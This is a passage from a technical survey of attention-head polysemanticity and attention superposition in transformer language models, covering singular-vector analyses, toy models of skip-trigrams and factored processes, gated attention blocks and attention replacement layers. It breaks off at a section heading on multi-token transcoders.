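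On ordinary text, many examples didn't obviously fit this rule, and some had nothing to do with places. In one text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". An earlier head had written features for Zambia into the residual stream at "a", so this was another mismatch between countries, though the words alone didn't show it. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they replaced it with other African countries, the median weight was 0.27, so the mismatch explains only part of the original 0.87.

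A more direct test of polysemanticity would be to find weights for several new heads, each with one of the behaviours, and check whether together they reproduce the original head's output. Luger and colleagues proposed this test for the line-width head but did not carry it out.

A faster approach is to use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to count the unrelated features that a head writes. But this can make a head with one job look polysemantic. A head that copies the token at the attended position follows one rule, but it writes a different output direction for each token, and an SAE needs separate features to describe them. Luger and colleagues raise this problem for all methods that build a layer's output from one-dimensional pieces, including Lorsa and multi-token transcoders. These methods split copying and succession (going from "Monday" to "Tuesday", say) among many features, though each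 might be better understood as a single behaviour. A survey that counts SAE features without grouping them will therefore tend to overcount polysemantic heads.

### Evidence from single tasks

Many claims about what a head does come from circuit studies, which look for a small set of components that reproduces a model's behaviour on one task. If most heads did many things, one might expect circuits for different tasks to share heads. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared the circuits for pairs of tasks and found that the vast majority of shared components were MLP layers. In the larger circuits, attention heads appeared mainly in only one of the two circuits being compared.

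This is some evidence for specialised heads, but the comparison favours that result because it compares whole MLP layers with single heads. GPT-2 small has 12 MLP layers and 144 heads, so two circuits in a model like this will almost certainly share MLP layers but can easily use different heads. A head with several jobs would also look specialised if only one of them was among the tasks.

Induction heads are the best candidates for heads with one main role. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared the circuits that models use for copying when the inputs come from different frequency bands. In the language model Pythia-1b, every head that the study labelled as an induction head belonged to the core that the circuits shared. In the smaller Pythia-410m, seven of eight did. These heads evidently keep their role when the inputs change. But all the inputs called for copying, so the result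 doesn't show whether the heads also do something else.

Researchers usually assign a component a role when removing it damages a behaviour, a linear probe can read the relevant information from its activation, and restoring the activation repairs the damage. Quirke (2026) argues in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* that a component can meet all three criteria and still fail a stricter test, because its activation does not carry the computation over to another prompt. A head that passes the usual tests may therefore matter for a task without containing the whole function it is named after.

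### Looking inside a head with singular vectors

Instead of comparing a head's behaviour on different texts, one can take its weights apart. Any matrix has a singular value decomposition, which for a QK circuit of rank 64 is

W_QK = σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + … + σ_64 u_64 v_64ᵀ

The vectors u_k are perpendicular to one another, and so are the vectors v_k. The singular values σ_k are positive and give the strength of each term. Substituting this into the attention score gives

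s_ij = Σ_k σ_k (x_i · u_k)(v_k · x_j)

The head therefore adds up 64 terms, each of which is the amount of u_k at the query position times the amount of v_k at the key position. If a head has several functions, we might hope that each function corresponds to a few of these terms.

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) tested this idea on GPT-2 small. They decomposed the QK and OV circuits of every head, along with the matrices of the MLP layers, and attached an adjustable mask between 0 and 1 to each singular direction. They trained the masks to switch off as many directions as possible while keeping the model's predictions close to the originals. They measured closeness by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical.

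The three tasks were the indirect object task described earlier, in which the model identifies who received something; the greater-than task, in which it completes a text with a suitable later number; and the gender pronoun task, in which it chooses between "he" and "she".

| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence | Exact match with original output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 91% | 0.21 | 77% |
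| Greater-than | 95% | 0.23 | 33% |
| Gender pronoun | 97% | 0.13 | 86% |

Accuracy fell from 79% to 70% on the indirect-object task and from 77% to 75% on the pronoun task. On the greater-than task, the reduced model matched the original in only a third of cases. Ahmad and colleagues describe the loss as minimal, which fits the pronoun task better than the other two. Still, a small fraction of the directions carries much of what each task requires, and the selected directions did much better than random ones or those with the largest singular values.

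The researchers then examined head 9.6 (head 6 in layer 9), which earlier circuit studies had identified as important for the indirect-object task. Its seventh singular direction separated people from actions. In their examples, activations averaged +3.52 for names and −4.44 for action words. The 28th direction responded to names in general, sometimes more strongly to a first mention. Its activation was 5.22 for the first mention of "Kevin" and 2.07 for the next. The top direction responded 20 to 25 times as strongly to the first token of any text as to later tokens. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the head carries out several independent computations.

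These directions show structure inside the head, but they are poor evidence that it is polysemantic. Separating people from actions and detecting names are closely related, and both would help a head whose only function is to find the right name. The direction for the first token also appears in other heads regardless of the task, so it may be a general way to keep a head inactive. Ahmad and colleagues say that these operations jointly support performance on the task. They also chose the directions because the masks marked them as useful for the task, so they were unlikely to find unrelated functions.

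The perpendicular directions are not evidence of separate functions either, because the decomposition produces them for every matrix. It doesn't even always produce a unique set. Suppose a head attends from cities to countries and from verbs to subjects, with equal strength and perpendicular directions for each. Its QK circuit is σ(abᵀ + cdᵀ), where a and b stand for the first pair and c and d for the second. But this matrix is also equal to

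(σ/2) [(a + c)(b + d)ᵀ + (a − c)(b − d)ᵀ]

Both forms are valid singular value decompositions once the vectors have length 1, and an algorithm may return either. One form has separate directions for cities and verbs, while each direction in the other form is a mixture of the two.

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledged that they had no formal justification for treating singular directions as meaningful functions. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, supplied part of one. They added an attention head to the toy model of superposition and trained it to attend when one given feature was in the query token and another was in the key token. With 20 features in ten dimensions, the head's top singular vectors lined up with the two features it needed. They proved that the QK circuit in this setting has rank 1, with singular vectors

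u_1 ∝ (XXᵀ)⁻¹ x_1 and v_1 ∝ (YYᵀ)⁻¹ y_1

Here x_1 and y_1 are the directions of the two features, and the columns of X and Y are the directions of all the features in queries and keys. If those features are spread evenly across all directions, the inverse matrices only rescale the result, and the singular vectors match the feature directions exactly. If the features cluster, the singular vectors tilt away from the feature directions, which reduces interference. They then resemble the probes of Garg and colleagues, which can read a feature without pointing in its direction.

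In a larger version, one head learned 20 pairs of features out of 100 features in 50 dimensions. The researchers gave the pairs different strengths, which avoided the problem of equal singular values. The 40 features that the head used became perpendicular to the rest, and all of them lined up with singular vectors. The other 60 features shared the remaining ten or so dimensions. This head is polysemantic if the 20 pairs are considered unrelated, but most of the superposition is among the features that the head doesn't use.

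Real heads may need more pairs than their dimensions can hold at right angles. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) suggests that each thing a head attends to may involve a small combination of singular vectors, so that a head of rank r can recognise more than r things. This would be feature superposition inside the head's queries and keys. The singular vectors would still be useful as coordinates, but one could no longer read each as a single function.

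### Does polysemanticity imply superposition?

Polysemantic heads don't by themselves show that a model uses superposition because, as Luger and colleagues point out, a head can write in many directions. People sometimes argue that if heads do several unrelated things, the model must have more jobs than heads and so must store the jobs in superposition. This reasoning is more plausible for neurons. A neuron outputs a single number, so a later layer that saw only this number couldn't tell whether a cat or a car had caused it, and would need other neurons to distinguish them. Luger and colleagues call this superposition by definition, which goes slightly too far, given the earlier case of two neurons that both respond to the same two features.

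Suppose a head has the circuits

W_QK = 8 (q_1 k_1ᵀ + q_2 k_2ᵀ + q_3 k_3ᵀ)

W_OV = w_1 v_1ᵀ + w_2 v_2ᵀ + w_3 v_3ᵀ

where the q vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and likewise the k, v and w vectors. Let 1 stand for years, 2 for split words and 3 for newlines. If the current token contains q_1 and one of 100 positions contains k_1, that position scores 8 and the others score 0. It gets 97% of the attention, and the head writes along w_1. A later component that takes the dot product with w_1 learns about years and nothing else.

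This head is polysemantic, but it implements its three features without other heads, using three of its 64 dimensions and no overlapping directions. A layer of 12 such heads would implement 36 attention features without splitting any of them between heads. So having more attention features than heads does not establish attention superposition.

The softmax still limits how well a head can do two jobs at once. If a query contained both q_1 and q_2, and a matching key for each was present, both positions would score 8 and each get about 49% of the attention, roughly halving each output. Sharing a head therefore works best for jobs that never arise at the same token. The line-width head seems well suited to this, since a token can't be both a newline and the end of a year. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether that head involves superposition.

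There are other routes to polysemanticity without superposition, and three of the explanations that people have proposed for neurons carry over to attention. The simplest is that the boundaries between jobs need not follow the boundaries between heads. Suppose two heads have the same pattern, with both attending to the previous token. Their joint output is

Σ_j A_ij (W_OV¹ + W_OV²) x_j

so only the sum of their OV circuits matters. One head could carry the previous token's language and the other its part of speech, or each could carry half of both. Later layers would receive the same vector. In the mixed version both heads look polysemantic, although there are only two jobs and two heads.

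Nonlinear computation can also make a head appear to do several things. In the earlier puzzle with texts such as "A C Q", one head attended to C or D when the text began with A, but to B when the text began with B. The head carries out a single rule, "report C or D unless B is present", through competition in the softmax, but someone who listed the tokens it attends to would give it two roles. Luger and colleagues point out that any head can implement "attend to this if present, otherwise to that" by giving the first kind of key a higher score. They don't know how often trained heads do this, because they have looked at only one pair of tokens at a time.

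A model could also compute with codes that don't correspond to meaningful features. If a model had memorised arbitrary facts about eight people, it could give each person a three-digit binary code, and three heads could each detect a 1 in a different digit. Each head would then attend to four people who have nothing in common, and only the three heads together would identify anyone. One can describe this as eight features in three dimensions, but it lacks the sparsity that superposition relies on, because each digit is 1 half the time. Trained models may never do anything so artificial, but if one did, a list of the unrelated tokens a head attends to would look much the same as in true superposition.

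### Independent factors, shared heads

It is hard to choose between these explanations in language models because nobody knows the full list of features or jobs. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (ICML 2026) avoids this problem by training transformers on artificial sequences for which researchers can work out the correct computation. Each sequence is generated by several hidden factors that change independently. To predict the next token, the model has to keep a separate estimate of each factor.

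*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) describes such a process with five factors. The estimate for each factor takes three dimensions, so a model that tracked every combination of factors would need 3⁵ = 243 dimensions, while one that tracked them separately would need at most 15. Trained transformers tended to track the factors separately, even when the residual stream had up to 480 dimensions, enough for every combination. They also represented the factors in subspaces at right angles to one another, so the factors did not overlap.

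*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* found that the model need not assign each factor its own head. Some heads specialised in one factor, some jointly updated a single factor, and others contributed to several factors at once. The arrangement depended on the number of heads, the course of training, and the spectrum of the process, meaning the eigenvalues that govern how its hidden factors change.

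To see why the spectrum matters, suppose a factor has three possible states, and information about its state loses 30% of its value with each step. Evidence from k tokens ago should then count 0.7^k as much as evidence from the current token. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) derives a transformer's attention patterns and OV outputs for a family of such processes. It starts from the equations for optimal prediction and adjusts them because attention combines evidence from all positions in parallel instead of updating step by step.

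In a simplified version of the problem with several factors, let A^h(k) be the weight that head h gives to the token k places back, and let c_a^h be the amount by which its OV circuit scales the evidence about factor a. If evidence about factor a decays at the rate λ_a, the model needs

Σ_h c_a^h A^h(k) ∝ λ_a^k

for every factor and every distance. Each factor constrains only a sum over heads. No condition applies to a single head, so many different divisions of labour satisfy the same equations.

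If two factors both decay at a rate of 0.7, one head can serve both. It needs only one pattern, and its OV circuit writes the two updates into perpendicular subspaces, where they don't interfere. Two factors with rates of 0.7 and 0.3 need at least two heads, because no single pattern can decay at both rates. The heads could specialise, with one for each rate. But they could also use the mixed patterns in this table, which assumes a long text:

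| Tokens back | Head 1 | Head 2 | Slow factor: 1.5 × head 1 − 0.5 × head 2 | Fast factor: 1.5 × head 2 − 0.5 × head 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 2 | 0.126 | 0.084 | 0.147 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.082 | 0.040 | 0.103 | 0.019 |

Neither head's attention pattern decays at a constant rate, and both heads contribute to both factors. Together, however, they give the slow factor weights that shrink by exactly 30% per token and the fast factor weights that shrink by 70%. Each head's pattern looks blurred and polysemantic when examined separately, even though the combined computation is exactly right and there are no more factors than heads.

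A factor with a negative rate requires two heads. If the rate is −0.7, the factor tends to flip at each step, so evidence from an odd number of tokens ago should count in the opposite direction. Attention weights can't be negative, so one head has to attend to tokens at even distances and another to tokens at odd distances, with the second head's OV circuit reversing the sign. The same two heads can also handle another factor with a rate of +0.7 if neither reverses the sign in that factor's subspace.

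*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* introduces effective subspace attention to recover the intended computation from such mixtures. This is a scalar that combines the heads' attention patterns with what their OV circuits send to one subspace. In the simplified setting, the quantity that fits this description is the left-hand side of the equation above:

E_a(k) = Σ_h c_a^h A^h(k)

The last two columns of the table give the effective attention, E_a, for the mixed heads. Unlike an ordinary attention weight, E_a can be negative, and it must be negative for the factor whose sign flips. It doesn't depend on how the model splits the computation among its heads, so two training runs with very different heads can have the same effective attention.

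The study is strong evidence against inferring superposition from polysemantic heads, because its heads share the work even though the factors have perpendicular subspaces. It is weaker evidence about how often this happens in language models. Computing effective attention requires knowing which subspace belongs to each factor. The researchers already knew the factors in these experiments, but in a language model they would first have to find them.

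Models trained on Sudoku are an intermediate case, because the rules suggest what the natural units are. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) examined such a model on 6,400 puzzles. Many heads in its middle layers attended mainly to particular boxes, or to horizontal or vertical groups of boxes, but heads didn't match these regions one to one. Some heads attended across a whole band of three boxes with a preference for one of them, and some parts of the board had several heads attending to them.

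For language models, the evidence is more indirect. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) broke a model's weight matrices into simpler subcomponents, many of which seemed to have specific semantic roles. Most of the query and key subcomponents had some weight in every head of their layer, and none belonged to one head alone. The researchers consider this only weak evidence that computations span several heads, because their method lets every subcomponent extend over all heads by default, and a small weight in a head may not affect where that head attends.

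## Attention superposition: definition and toy models

Attention superposition is a stronger claim than that heads do several things or that several heads work together. One can state it exactly by comparing the computation a layer would ideally perform with the one its heads actually perform.

Suppose the ideal computation is a sum of n attention features. Feature f has its own attention pattern a^f and its own matrix M_f, which determines what it moves:

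o_i = Σ_f Σ_j a^f_ij M_f x_j

A layer with H heads computes

o_i = Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij W_OV^h x_j

The layer holds its attention features in superposition if n is greater than H and it carries out at least some of the features only through combinations of heads that also serve other features. Because the combinations overlap, the features interfere. When one is active, the heads also write some of what another would have written. As in the 2022 toy model of feature superposition, the benefit of superposition outweighs this interference only if the features are sparse.

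He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, say that if the hypothesis is true, we should see attention features spread over several heads and heads that contain several attention features. Both occurred in the earlier example of two factors with different rates of decay, but that example wasn't superposition because it had only two factors for two heads. Attention superposition requires more features than heads, which is the hardest part to establish because it depends on what one counts as a single attention feature.

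Feature superposition, by contrast, can occur inside a single head. In their toy model of a head's singular vectors, Franco and colleagues also gave the head more pairs of features to match than it had dimensions. With a head dimension of 5 and up to 10 pairs, most singular vectors still corresponded to one feature each, and the remaining features mostly shared the smallest singular vector. The head couldn't separate the features that shared this direction, so it could match a feature from one pair with a feature from another. These features overlap, but they can't be spread over heads because the model has only one.

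Redundancy is easy to mistake for attention superposition. In *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda asked why models often have several induction heads, or several heads that copy the right name in the indirect-object task. Each group might be a single unit spread over several heads. On this view, the heads that push against the right name would be part of the same unit as the heads that copy it, rather than a separate "anti-circuit". But if the heads in a group are copies of one another, the model is using several heads for one feature, which is the opposite of compression.

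A model can also reduce interference by using many heads. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) constructs attention layers that divide relations between items among several heads, because the relations would interfere more in a single head. Dividing them matters most when the residual stream has far fewer dimensions than it needs to keep everything separate.

Finally, some algorithms need two heads. Most of the debate about the toy models has been over whether they show superposition or a previously unrecognised algorithm of this kind.

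### Skip-trigrams that one head cannot separate

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) introduced the idea in a short note, which asked readers to treat it like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. The researchers trained small one-layer transformers on random sequences of tokens in which certain skip-trigrams appeared more often than chance. They were most interested in sets of rules such as these:

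- 0 earlier, 1 now, so predict 4
- 0 earlier, 2 now, so predict 5

Such rules are called OV-incoherent because the head attends to token 0 in both cases, but the right output depends on the token it attends from, as with "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". A head that attends only to token 0 can therefore give the right answer a probability of at most 50%.

When incompatible rules outnumbered heads, the trained models spread the rules across the heads, and each rule in the published example involved at least two heads. Anthropic described this as superposition and warned that studying a head in isolation could be misleading.

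At this point the researchers did not know what algorithm the models were using. Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) reported that they had worked it out for a simpler model with two heads:

- Head 0 always attends to the current token. It predicts 4 if the current token is 1 and 5 if it is 2, as though 0 had appeared earlier.
- Head 1 attends to 0 if it is present, and otherwise to the current token. When it attends to 0 it writes nothing. When it attends to the current token it writes the negative of head 0's output.

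If each prediction raises a logit by β, the heads combine as follows:

| Text | Head 0 | Head 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with 0 earlier | +β on 4 | nothing | +β on 4 |
| 1, without 0 | +β on 4 | −β on 4 | nothing |
| 2, with 0 earlier | +β on 5 | nothing | +β on 5 |
| 2, without 0 | +β on 5 | −β on 5 | nothing |

A head that attends to the current token gives its OV circuit information it would otherwise lack, so these two heads can handle many OV-incoherent rules with zero loss. The head dimension limits the number of rules, because each OV circuit has to distinguish the current tokens. With 64 dimensions, it can distinguish 64 tokens without overlap. Having more rules than heads was therefore not a reason to expect superposition.

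In an ordinary one-layer model, a single head might be enough. The direct path from the current token's embedding to the logits could supply the prediction that head 0 makes, and head 1 would only have to cancel it when the token 0 was absent. The toy models had trivial embeddings, so the heads had to do both.

Trained models divided the work less neatly. Each head took a subset of the rules that looked arbitrary on its own. The researchers said they "no longer feel certain" that attention head superposition was the best description of their example. One critic went further, arguing that the task has two natural parts, a guess and a condition for cancelling it, and the model has two heads. On this view, the model looked overloaded only because the researchers had assumed that the task's natural parts were skip-trigrams, and a one-layer transformer is more than a collection of skip-trigrams.

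### Heads with opposite preferences

Later in 2023, two other researchers proposed a task that they thought would push models towards superposition. Each sequence contains two signal tokens from the set 1 to 4, some irrelevant tokens, and a final 0. At the 0, the model has to identify the two signal tokens. Their order doesn't matter and they can be the same, so there are ten possible answers. The token attended from is always 0, so the rules are not OV-incoherent. The task is difficult because what a head should write when it attends to a 3 depends on the other signal token.

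The researchers called this OV-coherent superposition. They trained a one-layer model with two heads and no MLP layers, and it learned to answer perfectly. Each head had a strict ranking of the signal tokens and attended to the highest-ranked one present. One head's ranking, from highest to lowest, was 2, 3, 4, 1, and the other's was the reverse, so together the heads attended to both signal tokens in any pair.

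The order of preference also tells a head something about tokens it isn't attending to. Suppose the signals are 3 and 4:

1. The first head attends to 3. Since it would have attended to a 2 if there had been one, it can rule out the pair 2 and 3. It raises the logits for 3 with 1, 3 with 3, and 3 with 4.
2. The second head attends to 4. It would have preferred a 1, so it raises the logits for 4 with 2, 4 with 3, and 4 with 4.
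3. Only the pair 3 and 4 gets a boost from both heads, so it has the highest logit.

Competition in the softmax lets a head's output depend on more than the token it attends to, as in the earlier puzzle with texts such as "A C Q".

A critic pointed out that a single head could do the whole task if its head dimension is at least four. The head attends equally to both signal tokens. Each signal token contributes 2 to every pair that contains it once and 3 to the pair that contains it twice. If the signals are 3 and 4, the contributions add up to 4 for the correct pair and at most 3 for any other. If both signals are 3, they add up to 6 for the correct pair and at most 4 for any other. Attention averages the contributions, which halves these totals but doesn't change their order.

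The main model had two heads with a head dimension of five, which was more than enough for this solution. The critic argued that the task therefore doesn't contain more attention features than heads, and that each head was doing about half of one job. A model can spread a computation over several components for efficiency or error correction, even when it doesn't have more computations than components. The critic suspected that what people had called superposition, in both this task and the skip-trigram one, was an algorithm they had not yet understood.

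One of the two researchers later agreed that they had used the term loosely, and that polysemantic heads, shared work and interference are not enough to make something superposition. The same researcher added that a model with two heads and a head dimension of only one still solved the task perfectly, even though the simple one-head solution isn't available at that size. Models with larger heads could have used the simple solution but learned the opposite preferences anyway. The experiment is therefore good evidence that heads can divide important tokens among themselves, but much weaker evidence about what happens when a model has too few heads.

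### Five attention features in two heads

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (January 2024) built its target from five known attention features, each with its own attention pattern and OV circuit, rather than choosing a task and guessing its natural parts. It then made a model reproduce the target with two heads.

The OV circuits were random but fixed. For each training example, the researchers generated a residual stream of random numbers and a random attention pattern for each feature. Both the patterns and the OV circuits were highly sparse, with most entries equal to zero. The target was the sum of the five features' outputs, passed through a ReLU.

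The model received the five attention patterns as input and learned only a mixing matrix, which combined the five patterns into two and the five OV circuits into two. The model then applied the two mixed heads to the residual stream and passed the result through a ReLU. Training minimised the squared difference between this output and the target.

The algebra shows why this resembles the toy model of 2022. Let m_f be the pair of numbers that gives the share of feature f in each head. Before the ReLU, the output of the two heads is

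Σ_f Σ_g (m_f · m_g) Σ_j a^f_ij M_g x_j

When f and g are the same, the term is feature f's correct output, scaled by the squared length of m_f. When they differ, the term is interference, in which feature f's attention pattern moves the information that feature g should move. Its size is the dot product of m_f and m_g, as with feature directions in the 2022 model.

Anthropic plotted the five pairs of numbers as points in a plane, and their geometry strongly resembled the 2022 results, in which five sparse features formed a pentagon.

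The researchers saw signs of attention superposition when the OV circuits were sparse, but tended not to when they were dense. A plausible reason is that a sparse OV circuit reads and writes only a few entries of the residual stream, so misdirected information mostly lands away from the correct output, where the ReLU can remove it if it is negative. A dense circuit would spread the same error over everything the layer writes. If this is right, attention superposition should be less useful for features that copy large amounts of information than for those that move a single fact.

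This model avoids the main objection to the earlier ones because it has five attention features by construction and can't get around the shortage of heads by attending to some other token. Its weakness is that it has no queries, keys or softmax to compute attention, and its mixed patterns can contain negative weights or weights that don't sum to 1, which real heads can't produce. The result shows that sharing heads can reduce error when patterns are free to mix, but not that heads with a softmax can learn to mix them this way. The same researchers also asked for toy models that resemble part of a language model and demonstrably avoid superposition, to provide alternatives to the hypothesis.

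Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, cite the toy model as part of the reason they looked for attention superposition in real language models.

### Three rules in two heads

A small example shows how heads might be shared when attention weights must be positive. Suppose three query tokens, P, Q and R, should each produce a different output, p, q or r, but only if a source token S appears earlier. Two heads can attend to S with different weights. Any remaining attention goes to a default token, which adds nothing to the heads' output.

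When they attend fully to S, head 1 writes logits of 1, 0.71 and 0 for the three outputs, and head 2 writes 0, 0.71 and 1. The totals are:

| Query token | Head 1's weight on S | Head 2's weight on S | Logit for p | Logit for q | Logit for r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Q | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 1 |

The right output always has a logit of 1, and its nearest rival has 0.71. Neither head alone gives the right answer for Q. (A softmax can only approach weights of exactly 0 and 1, but it can get as close as needed.)

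If one plots each query's two weights as a point, the points lie on a quarter of a circle. The logit for each output is the cosine of the angle between the query's point and the point of the query that calls for that output. With k evenly spaced queries, the margin between the right output and its nearest rival is

1 − cos(90° / (k − 1))

The margin between the logits of the right output and its nearest rival is 0.29 for three queries, about 0.08 for five and 0.015 for ten. The heads can make up for a small margin by writing larger logits. To make the right output ten times as likely as its nearest rival, they would have to multiply all the logits by about 8 with three queries and about 30 with five. A smaller margin would also require more precise attention weights, because a small error could favour the wrong output.

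This can reasonably be called superposition, because there are three rules but only two heads, the rule for Q exists only as a combination of heads, and the unwanted logits look like interference. For a fixed source token, the table of logits is a sum of one rank-one term per head, so its rank can't exceed the number of heads. A table with 1 for each right output and 0 elsewhere has rank 3, so two heads can't produce it. They can succeed only because the right output can have the largest logit without the others being zero.

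However, the heads can also be seen as using a simple code in which two numbers identify the query token. The current token is always one of P, Q and R, so only one of the three rules applies at a time, whereas features in superposition are sometimes active together. A model that can attend to its current token would have little reason to use this code, because the two-head algorithm from July 2023 handles the same rules without shrinking the margins.

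The example looks more like superposition if P, Q and R are features in the residual stream instead of tokens, as they might be in a later layer. A position could then contain both P and R. If it did, both heads would attend fully to S, and the logits would be 1 for p, 1.42 for q and 1 for r. The model would predict q, which is the correct output for neither feature. This kind of mistake is characteristic of superposition. It would happen only when P and R appeared together, so the arrangement would work well if that was rare.

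*Summing Up the Facts* gives a similar example with negative logits. Head X adds 1, 2 and −2 to the logits for outputs A, B and C, and head Y adds 1, −2 and 2. If the context calls for A, both heads are active and the totals are 2, 0 and 0. If it calls for B, only X is active, and if it calls for C, only Y is. In each case, the right output has the highest logit by at least 1. But a context that called for both B and C would activate both heads and produce A. Testing such combinations would be a good way to distinguish superposition from a code, if one already knew which features to combine.

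### Separating rules with gates

If a model has spread its rules over shared heads, one might try to rebuild the layer with one rule per head. In 2023, another group of researchers tried this with gated attention blocks. They train a second attention layer to reproduce the outputs of the original, and change it in several ways:

- The new layer has more heads than the original, twice as many in their experiments.
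- Each head has an extra set of small queries and keys. Their dot product, limited to between 0 and 1, gives a gate for each pair of positions, and the head multiplies its attention weight by this gate.
- Training adds a penalty when several heads have open gates for the same pair of positions. The penalty is lower for one open gate than for two half-open ones, so it favours using a single head.

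They also kept the value and output weights at a fixed size. Otherwise, the layer could have avoided the penalty by making its gates tiny and its weights huge.

The method was first tested on a one-layer model with four heads and five OV-incoherent rules, all beginning with the token 0. A head counted as encoding a rule if the model still preferred the right answer after any combination of the other heads was removed. By this criterion, the original model encoded four rules in single heads and spread the fifth across all four heads. The eight-head gated layer encoded every rule in a single head. The method also worked on the other trained models and on models whose weights were set by hand to make heads share rules.

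The gated layer shows that one head per rule is enough to reproduce the model's behaviour, but the original model may not have used superposition, because the gated layer learns to match outputs and might use a different algorithm. The researchers did not work out how their original trained models combined their heads. The rules were similar to those in Anthropic's experiments, so the original models might also have predicted an answer and cancelled it when 0 was absent.

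The penalty applies only to heads that connect the same two positions in the same layer. It therefore can't separate heads that cooperate by attending to different tokens, as in the task with opposite preferences, or heads that share work across layers.

It can also fail when all the heads attend to the same token. Suppose there are three jobs, and each has to copy more information than fits in one head. Heads 1 and 2 could share the first job, heads 2 and 3 the second, and heads 3 and 1 the third. With six heads, each job could have its own pair, which would be much easier to interpret. But each job would still need two open gates, so the penalty would be the same and would not push training toward the clearer arrangement.

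### Heads that add and subtract

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) uses a toy model to show how a computation can depend on two heads even when heads are not scarce. It reduces the indirect-object task to a few symbols. Two different names appear, one of them appears again, and after a marker the model has to give the name that appeared only once. With six possible names, there are only 60 sequences.

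A one-layer model with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%. A model with two heads was always right. The single head had eight dimensions and the two heads had four each, so the total was the same. The improvement came from having a second attention pattern and a second OV circuit.

In the successful model, the first head attended to both names in the opening pair and wrote roughly their sum. The second head attended to the repeated name and to the other name, and wrote roughly the correct name minus the incorrect one. Adding these gives

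(correct + incorrect) + (correct − incorrect) = 2 × correct

The incorrect name cancels. In practice the heads did not fit this description exactly, because the second head's output also had a component in the direction of the sum.

This resembles the two-head algorithm for skip-trigrams. One head's output is partly wrong, and the other head corrects it. Removing either head would break the computation, and someone who looked only at the first might conclude that the model couldn't tell the names apart. But there is one task and two heads, so this isn't superposition. Adhikari also trained a model with two layers and one head in each, which did about as well. Its second head used the first head's output for its queries and values, so two heads can do this task with different algorithms.

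*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) offers more tentative evidence from another small model. The model's second-layer heads never learned to attend only to the correct token, and their average attention to it levelled off at around 0.8. The paper suggests that the heads may be in superposition, partly because of how they interact when some are removed. Imperfect attention could also come from a code or from heads that correct one another, as in the example with two rates of decay.

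The clearest case of heads taking on extra jobs when they are scarce comes from He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*. They trained one-layer attention models on regression problems, in which the model sees example inputs with their answers and has to predict the answer for a new input. A useful way to do this is to weight each example's answer by how similar its input is to the new one, counting dissimilar examples negatively. Because attention weights can't be negative, this takes two heads. A positive head attends more to similar inputs, a negative head attends more to dissimilar ones, and the model subtracts the second average from the first. For a small constant γ and a similarity s, this works because

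exp(γs) − exp(−γs) ≈ 2γs

One regression task therefore naturally uses two heads. The researchers then trained models on two tasks at once. Each task depended on four of the six input variables, and the tasks shared two variables. With four heads, each task could have had its own pair. With fewer, individual heads took part in both tasks, and one acted as the negative head for the first task and the positive head for the second.

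He, Pan and colleagues call this a superposition phenomenon. Whether it meets the definition above depends on what counts as an attention feature. If each task is one feature, the model had two features and at least three heads. If each positive or negative comparison is a separate feature, four features share fewer than four heads.

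## Evidence for attention superposition in language models

In the toy models, researchers chose the attention features and could count them. Nobody has such a list for a language model, so nobody can check directly whether a layer has more attention features than heads. Most studies use an indirect test. They train a substitute for an attention layer to reproduce the original layer's output. The substitute has many simple units, only a few of which are active at a time. Ameisen and colleagues call a model containing such substitutes a replacement model. If the units are interpretable, they are candidates for attention features, and researchers can check how many of the original heads each unit draws on. If the hypothesis is right, some units should need several heads, and some heads should contribute to several units. However, the results depend partly on the form researchers choose for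 the units.

Anthropic published the first large set of such experiments in April 2025. Jermyn and colleagues called the results preliminary and gave few figures. Most of the work used an 18-layer transformer.

### The attention replacement layer

The most direct approach is to train a new attention layer with many more heads than the original and hope that each new head learns one attention feature. Jermyn and colleagues called this an attention replacement layer. The new heads had to be simple as well as numerous, so training penalised each one for the size of its two circuits. The penalty they settled on was

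(‖W_QK‖\* × ‖W_OV‖\*)^β, with β between ½ and 1

where ‖W‖\* is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values.

The limits on β make the penalty lower when unrelated rules are in separate heads but a single complex rule stays in one head. With β = 0.75, if one head holds four independent skip-trigrams, each of strength 1, both its nuclear norms are 4 and its penalty is 16^0.75 = 8. Assigning one skip-trigram to each of four heads lowers the total penalty to 4. An induction head that matches tokens along four dimensions and copies four dimensions of information regardless of the match also has a penalty of 8. But splitting its copying among four heads would raise the total to 4 × 4^0.75, or about 11.3, because each head would have to repeat the whole matching circuit.

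The replacement layer did not train well. Some of its heads implemented particular skip-trigrams, and others seemed to perform induction, but the results were always messy. The researchers blamed the training set-up, which was hard to scale to large numbers of heads and had many adjustable settings with no clear measure for comparing them. They still thought the approach could probably work. Because the training set-up may explain the failure and only a few heads were interpretable, the experiment is little evidence for or against attention superposition.

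### Multi-token transcoders

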